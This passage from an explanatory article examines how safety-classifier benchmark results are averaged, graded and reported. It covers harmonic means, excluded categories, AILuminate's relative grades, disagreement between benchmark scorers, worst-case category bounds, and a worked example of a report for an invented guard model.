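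The geometric mean also needs a rule for zeros, because one zero makes the whole product zero. HiveTrace's formula covers only groups that score above zero. If the leaderboard leaves out the other groups, a guard that scores 0% on a group could outrank one that scores 1% on it.

HiveTrace acknowledges that it publishes neither sample sizes nor confidence intervals, so small differences in rank may be due to chance. This is a bigger problem for a harmonic mean than for an arithmetic mean, because the lowest scores influence it most and small datasets are the most likely to score low by chance.

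### What an average covers and what it leaves out

Leaving out a category can change a ranking more than changing the formula does. *Yuvion LLM* (2026), which presents safety models from Alibaba, tests nine models on five kinds of harmful content and gives two averages of macro F1, one of which excludes "spam and flooding". The last column comes from the published category scores.

| Model | Spam and flooding | Mean of all five | Mean without spam | Harmonic mean of all five |
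|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuvion-32B | 57.2 | 86.8 | 94.2 | 83.4 |
| Yuvion-8B | 41.9 | 82.8 | 93.1 | 74.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.1 | 85.6 | 88.5 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 75.7 | 82.4 | 84.1 | 82.3 |

If spam is excluded, Yuvion-8B rises from sixth place to second. Yuvion-32B ranks first on both published averages but would rank fourth on the harmonic mean, behind DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-Max and GPT-5.4. The overview chart on the paper's first page shows 94.2 for Yuvion-32B, not 86.8.

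The paper reports a second average that leaves out spam because ordinary messages on shopping platforms can look like spam, which makes the labels ambiguous. That is a fair reason to distrust the category, but ambiguous labels can't easily explain all of Yuvion-32B's weakness on spam, since Qwen3-32B, the model it is built on, scores 18.5 points higher. Publishing both averages is good practice, and the one that covers every category should be the headline unless the developer decided to exclude spam before seeing any scores.

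An average over all categories can also fail to represent any of them. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to imitate Llama Guard 3 8B. They also tested Llama Guard 3 8B itself, which had a macro F1 of 0.556 on their main test.

| Category | Items | Llama Guard 3 8B's F1 |
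|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 200 | 0.775 |
| Sexual content | 300 | 0.734 |
| Self-harm | 100 | 0.684 |
| Hate and defamation | 200 | 0.513 |
| Harmful advice | 76 | 0.416 |
| Sensitive information | 200 | 0.389 |
| Illicit acts | 100 | 0.384 |

No category's F1 is within 0.04 of the macro F1, which is the mean across categories. The 95% interval for the macro F1, 0.524 to 0.586, shows how precisely the test measures that mean, but a reader could easily mistake it for the range of performance across categories. The classifiers trained on Llama Guard's labels were also weak on the last three categories. Cruz Filho and colleagues suspect that the category definitions, rather than the models, are the cause.

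Averaging over benchmarks raises the same questions. *RePolicy* (2026) averages F1 over six agent safety benchmarks and weights them equally, although they range from 289 to 2,653 examples. An example in the smallest therefore counts roughly nine times as much as one in the largest. The benchmarks also have different shares of unsafe items, and F1 changes with that share, so the average combines numbers on different scales.

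Some developers balance the test set instead of reweighting the results. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, wrote harmful questions that Wikipedia articles can answer. Their full set has 987 questions, 304 of them about explosives. They also released a balanced set of 346, with at most 20 questions in any of its 20 subcategories, and used it for their analysis. The balanced set takes less compute to run and its total is easier to interpret, but it discards 284 questions about explosives. Running the full set and giving each subcategory equal weight would keep the precision those extra questions provide.

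### How AILuminate turns hazards into a grade

AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, gives chat systems a grade instead of a percentage. It sends them requests in 12 hazard categories, such as privacy and violent crimes, and an automated evaluator decides which responses violate the benchmark's standard. The grade depends on how a system's share of violating responses compares with that of a reference system.

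| Grade | Violating responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times the reference |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference |

The reference combines the two best-scoring "accessible" systems, meaning models with open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. Each system gets a grade for each hazard and an overall grade based on all its responses.

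An earlier version was stricter about the overall grade. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) covered seven hazards and used the lowest hazard grade as the overall grade, to reduce the risk of overstating a system's safety. Five of the 13 systems tested got the worst overall grade, but only three of them got it on every hazard. A pooled total would have been a poor choice for that version, because 27,250 of its 43,090 prompts were about hate. There were so many hate prompts because the developers had filled templates with the names of many protected groups.

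AILuminate's English test has 1,000 prompts per hazard, so its pooled total is also an equal-weight mean of the hazard results. Equal counts remove the imbalance, but good results on some hazards can still offset bad results on others. Suppose the reference system violates the standard in 2% of responses, overall and on each hazard. A system with no violations on 11 hazards and a 36% violation rate on the twelfth would have an overall rate of 3%, which is still "Good". Its grade on the twelfth hazard would be "Poor", so the hazard grades would reveal the problem.

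Relative grades also depend on how well the reference does on each hazard. MLCommons' *General Purpose Ai Chat Benchmark 0.5 Zh Cn Practice Ensemble*, a report on a Chinese test still in development, prints a scale for each hazard. The scales fit the multiples in the table above and imply that the reference violated the standard in about 60% of responses on indiscriminate weapons and 32% on defamation. A system that violated the standard in 29% of responses on each hazard would therefore be graded "Very Good" on weapons but only "Good" on defamation. On nine of the 12 hazards, three times the reference rate is more than 100%, so no system could be graded "Poor" even if every response were a violation.

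These reference rates are far higher than those in the 2024 paper, where they ranged from 0.3% to 3.0%, so the finished test may not have this problem. But the example shows why a relative grade needs the underlying percentage next to it. An unchanged system's grade can also fall if the reference improves.

The 2024 paper calls converting percentages into grades an open problem. It considers fixed cut-offs, which are easy to understand but hard to justify, and ranking systems against each other, which can penalise a safe system when the others are also safe. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, a page of published grades, warns that a good result means only that the test found no critical weakness.

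### Do benchmarks agree about a category?

Averaging one category over several benchmarks makes sense only if the benchmarks measure roughly the same thing in that category. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, tested this with five benchmarks whose categories all come from AI providers' usage policies: HarmEval, HEx-PHI, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and ForbiddenQuestions. They separated each benchmark into its prompts and its scorer, meaning the judge model with its instructions, rubric and threshold. For 13 open models, they graded the responses to each benchmark's prompts with all five scorers, giving 25 combinations of prompts and scorer. Each model answered each prompt once, so differences between scorers on the same prompts can't come from differences in the answers.

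The scorers gave very different unsafe rates for the same responses. ForbiddenQuestions' own scorer marked 97% of the responses to its prompts as unsafe, while StrongREJECT's scorer marked about 45% and JailbreakBench's about 12%. Across the models, the median standard deviation of the unsafe rate was 15.5 points when the scorer changed and 9.9 points when the prompts changed. Changing the scorer had the larger effect for only eight of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive.

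They also ranked the models within each harm category and used correlations to check how well the rankings matched. A correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Category | Same category, different benchmarks | Different categories, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Fraud and deception | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Economic harm | 0.81 | 0.81 |
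| Physical harm | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Malware | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Illegal activity | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Financial advice | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Political campaigning | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Privacy | 0.29 | 0.69 |

If a category score measures that category, one benchmark's privacy ranking should match another benchmark's privacy ranking more closely than it matches its own benchmark's rankings on fraud or malware. Only the first four categories pass this test, three of them by less than 0.01. With 13 models, such small margins mean little either way. The bottom three categories fail by clear margins. A model's privacy rank depends more on which benchmark is used than on anything the benchmarks' privacy categories have in common.

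Khan and Hadfield-Menell read the responses that scorers disagreed on most and found that many were borderline, such as an explanation of how data breaches expose private information. Some scorers penalise any substantial explanation, while others penalise a response only if it contains usable detail. The prompts in a matched category may also differ in kind between benchmarks, because the study matched categories by name.

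It is therefore reasonable to average several benchmarks' fraud scores, at least for ranking models, but not their privacy scores. A privacy average would combine different definitions of a violation and depend on which benchmarks the evaluator happened to include. It is better to report each privacy score separately, with the judge and rubric that produced it.

Averaging raw scores with equal weights can also let the benchmarks on which the models' scores vary most determine the ranking. For example, a scorer that labels nearly every response unsafe adds about the same amount to every model's average, so it barely affects the ranking.

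A model that is bad on malware also tends to be bad on fraud, but these high correlations between categories are only weak support for reporting a single total. Three of the 13 models were "abliterated", meaning that someone had removed their tendency to refuse, and such models are unsafe in almost every category. Closely matched models in the middle of the ranking are harder to order. One model fine-tuned for finance moved across nine rank positions depending on the combination of prompts and scorer. Two versions of the same guard are more like these middle-ranked models, so agreement between categories about the most extreme models doesn't help much in choosing between them.

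### What the report should contain

A good report lets readers calculate a different headline number if they disagree with the developer's choice. For version 2 of the guard, the main facts fit in a short table. The threshold, output and release details are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Part of the report | Entry for version 2 |
|---|---|
| Test set | 2,000 prompts, each with one label |
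| Confusion matrix | 140 hits, 60 misses, 18 false alarms, 1,782 benign prompts let through |
| Majority baseline | 90%, for a guard that never flags anything |
| Threshold | 0.5, the default, not tuned on these prompts |
| Prevalence of harm | 10% in the test set, about 0.1% expected in use |
| Expected precision in use | 6.5%, or about 14 false alarms for each catch |
| Invalid outputs | None; the scoring rule would count them as wrong |
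| Item-level results | Score, label and category for every prompt, under a numbered ID |

The results by category go in a second table, with the intervals and the changes from version 1.

| Category | Prompts | Correct | Accuracy (95% interval) | Version 1 | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 1,800 | 1,782 | 99% (98.4% to 99.4%) | 95% | 8 | 80 |
| Fraud | 120 | 102 | 85% (78% to 90%) | 80% | 8 | 14 |
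| Self-harm | 60 | 30 | 50% (38% to 62%) | 80% | 20 | 2 |
| Weapons | 20 | 8 | 40% (22% to 61%) | 70% | 7 | 1 |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,922 | 96.1% (95.2% to 96.9%) | 93.4% | 43 | 97 |

The "lost" and "gained" columns are worth including because readers need them to test for a regression and can't work them out from the two accuracies.

The report has to explain how the developer chose the threshold, since tuning on the wrong data can improve a score without improving the guard. Cruz Filho and colleagues explain that they set a threshold of 0.5 for every classifier because their development set had no harmless prompts. Tuning on that set would have lowered the thresholds with no penalty for false alarms.

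The paper also includes a confusion matrix that shows why readers need the expected prevalence of harmful prompts. Llama Guard 3 8B caught 4,241 of 5,761 harmful prompts and flagged 29 of 600 harmless ones, a precision of 99.3%. The paper observes that almost nothing the classifiers block is harmless, which holds for a test set that is 91% harmful. With the same error rates and one harmful prompt in 1,000, precision would be about 1.5%.

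A report should state how many outputs were invalid and the rule for handling them. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) audited tests of cybersecurity knowledge and found that Gemma-4 scored 45.7% when software extracted the answer from its text and 86.6% when software compared the probabilities of the possible answers. A reader who sees only one of these scores can't tell how much of it is due to the extraction method. The report should also include items that the evaluator couldn't score. Cruz Filho and colleagues state that 441 of their 6,802 test items had labels that didn't fit their categories, and explain why.

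When a judge model grades the answers, Khan and Hadfield-Menell recommend publishing the model and its version, the settings, the scoring prompt, the rubric, the threshold, the evidence that the judge is accurate, and the rule for combining scores. They also ask developers to say which other scoring methods they considered and whether the conclusion holds when the method changes.

Item-level results are the most useful part of the report for other researchers, who can use them to try other thresholds and weights, look for clusters of related prompts, and compare a third model with the first two. Some prompts are too dangerous to publish, and publishing any prompt makes it easier for developers to train on the test. Releasing the results under numbered IDs, without the text, avoids both problems and keeps most of the benefit. Outsiders can't check the labels without the text, but a trusted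 auditor could read the withheld prompts and check them.

Most readers will see only the summary, so it has to include the bad news. One for version 2 might read:

> Version 2 flags far fewer harmless prompts than version 1, but it misses more self-harm prompts and probably more weapons prompts. It caught 30 of 60 self-harm prompts, compared with 48 for version 1, and 8 of 20 weapons prompts, compared with 14. Twenty prompts are too few to measure the loss on weapons precisely. Across all 200 harmful prompts, recall fell from 79% to 70%, while the false-alarm rate on 1,800 benign prompts fell from 5% to 1%. Total accuracy rose from 93.4% to 96.1%, mainly because 90% of the prompts are benign; a guard that never flagged anything would score 90%. If one in 1,000 real requests is harmful, about 6.5% of version 2's flags will be correct. Version 2 should not replace version 1 in products where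 people may discuss self-harm until the developer has found out why it misses more of those prompts.

The recommendation is a judgement, and a developer with different priorities might reach another one from the same numbers.

### Reading a report that gives only the total

Many reports give only a total, but a reader who knows a category's share of the test set can still work out how bad its result could be. If total accuracy is a, the share of items with wrong answers is 1 − a. In the worst case, all of the errors are in one category. If that category has a share s of the items:

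Category accuracy ≥ 1 − (1 − a) / s, or zero if that is negative

For version 2, the total accuracy a is 96.1% and self-harm prompts are 3% of the test. The formula gives 1 − 0.039 / 0.03 = −0.3, so the lower limit on self-harm accuracy is zero. Version 2 made 78 errors and the test has only 60 self-harm prompts, so a reader who sees only the total can't rule out that version 2 got all 60 wrong.

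| Share of the test set | Lowest possible accuracy with a total of 96.1% |
|---|---|
| 1% (weapons) | 0% |
| 3% (self-harm) | 0% |
| 6% (fraud) | 35% |
| 10% (all harmful prompts) | 61% |
| 90% (benign) | 95.7% |

The model could have failed completely in any category whose share of the dataset is no larger than the total error rate. To guarantee even 50% accuracy on self-harm, total accuracy would have to be at least 98.5%.

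The confusion matrix doesn't show how well version 2 handled self-harm. Version 2 missed 60 harmful prompts, and there are exactly 60 self-harm prompts, so it could have caught all of them or none.

If a report doesn't give each category's share of the test set, the reader can assume plausible shares and work out how low the worst category's score could be. Anthropic's June 2026 card gave Mythos 5 an overall score of 97.09% on single harmful requests in 16 policy areas. If the areas had equal shares, the score in the worst area could be as low as 53%, with all the failures in that area. The card has separate results for some areas, so the reader needs this calculation only for the others.

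The same reasoning works for an equal-weight mean, where each of K categories has a share of 1/K. Version 1's mean of 81.25% over four categories implies that every category scored at least 25%. Version 2's mean of 68.5% is low enough that one category could have scored 0%.

These figures are limits rather than estimates, and the real accuracy is usually much higher than the lower limit because errors are rarely all in one category. The calculation is mainly useful for deciding when to ask the developer for the per-category results.

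### When decision-makers want one number

Managers, buyers and regulators often want a single number, for good reasons. A release decision is yes or no, a buyer may be comparing thirty products, and a bad result is easy to overlook in a table with forty rows. The 2024 MLCommons paper points out that people already rely on simple grades for films, the energy efficiency of buildings and the safety of cars.

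But a rule suits a yes-or-no decision better than an average does. Before testing, the developer can set a minimum accuracy for each harmful category and a maximum false-alarm rate, then use the headline to report whether the guard meets them. If the minimum is 65% and the maximum is 5%, the headline for version 2 would be "Fails on self-harm (50%) and weapons (40%)". That is as quick to read as "96.1% accurate" and much more useful to someone deciding whether to release it. If several versions pass, a composite score is a reasonable way to rank them.

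The rule is harder to apply to small categories. Version 1 got 70% on weapons, which is above the minimum, but the interval runs from 48% to 85%. The rule has to allow "not enough data" as a result, and a developer who releases the guard anyway should know that the data was insufficient.

Sometimes a report has room for only one number, as in a leaderboard column. The pooled total is the right choice if the test set resembles real traffic and readers want to know how often the guard will be wrong. For a benchmark of separate harms, it is easier to defend a mean that weights harmful and benign items equally overall, and each harm equally within the harmful half. Either number is much less likely to mislead with the lowest category beside it, as in "96.1% overall, lowest 40% (weapons, 8 of 20)".
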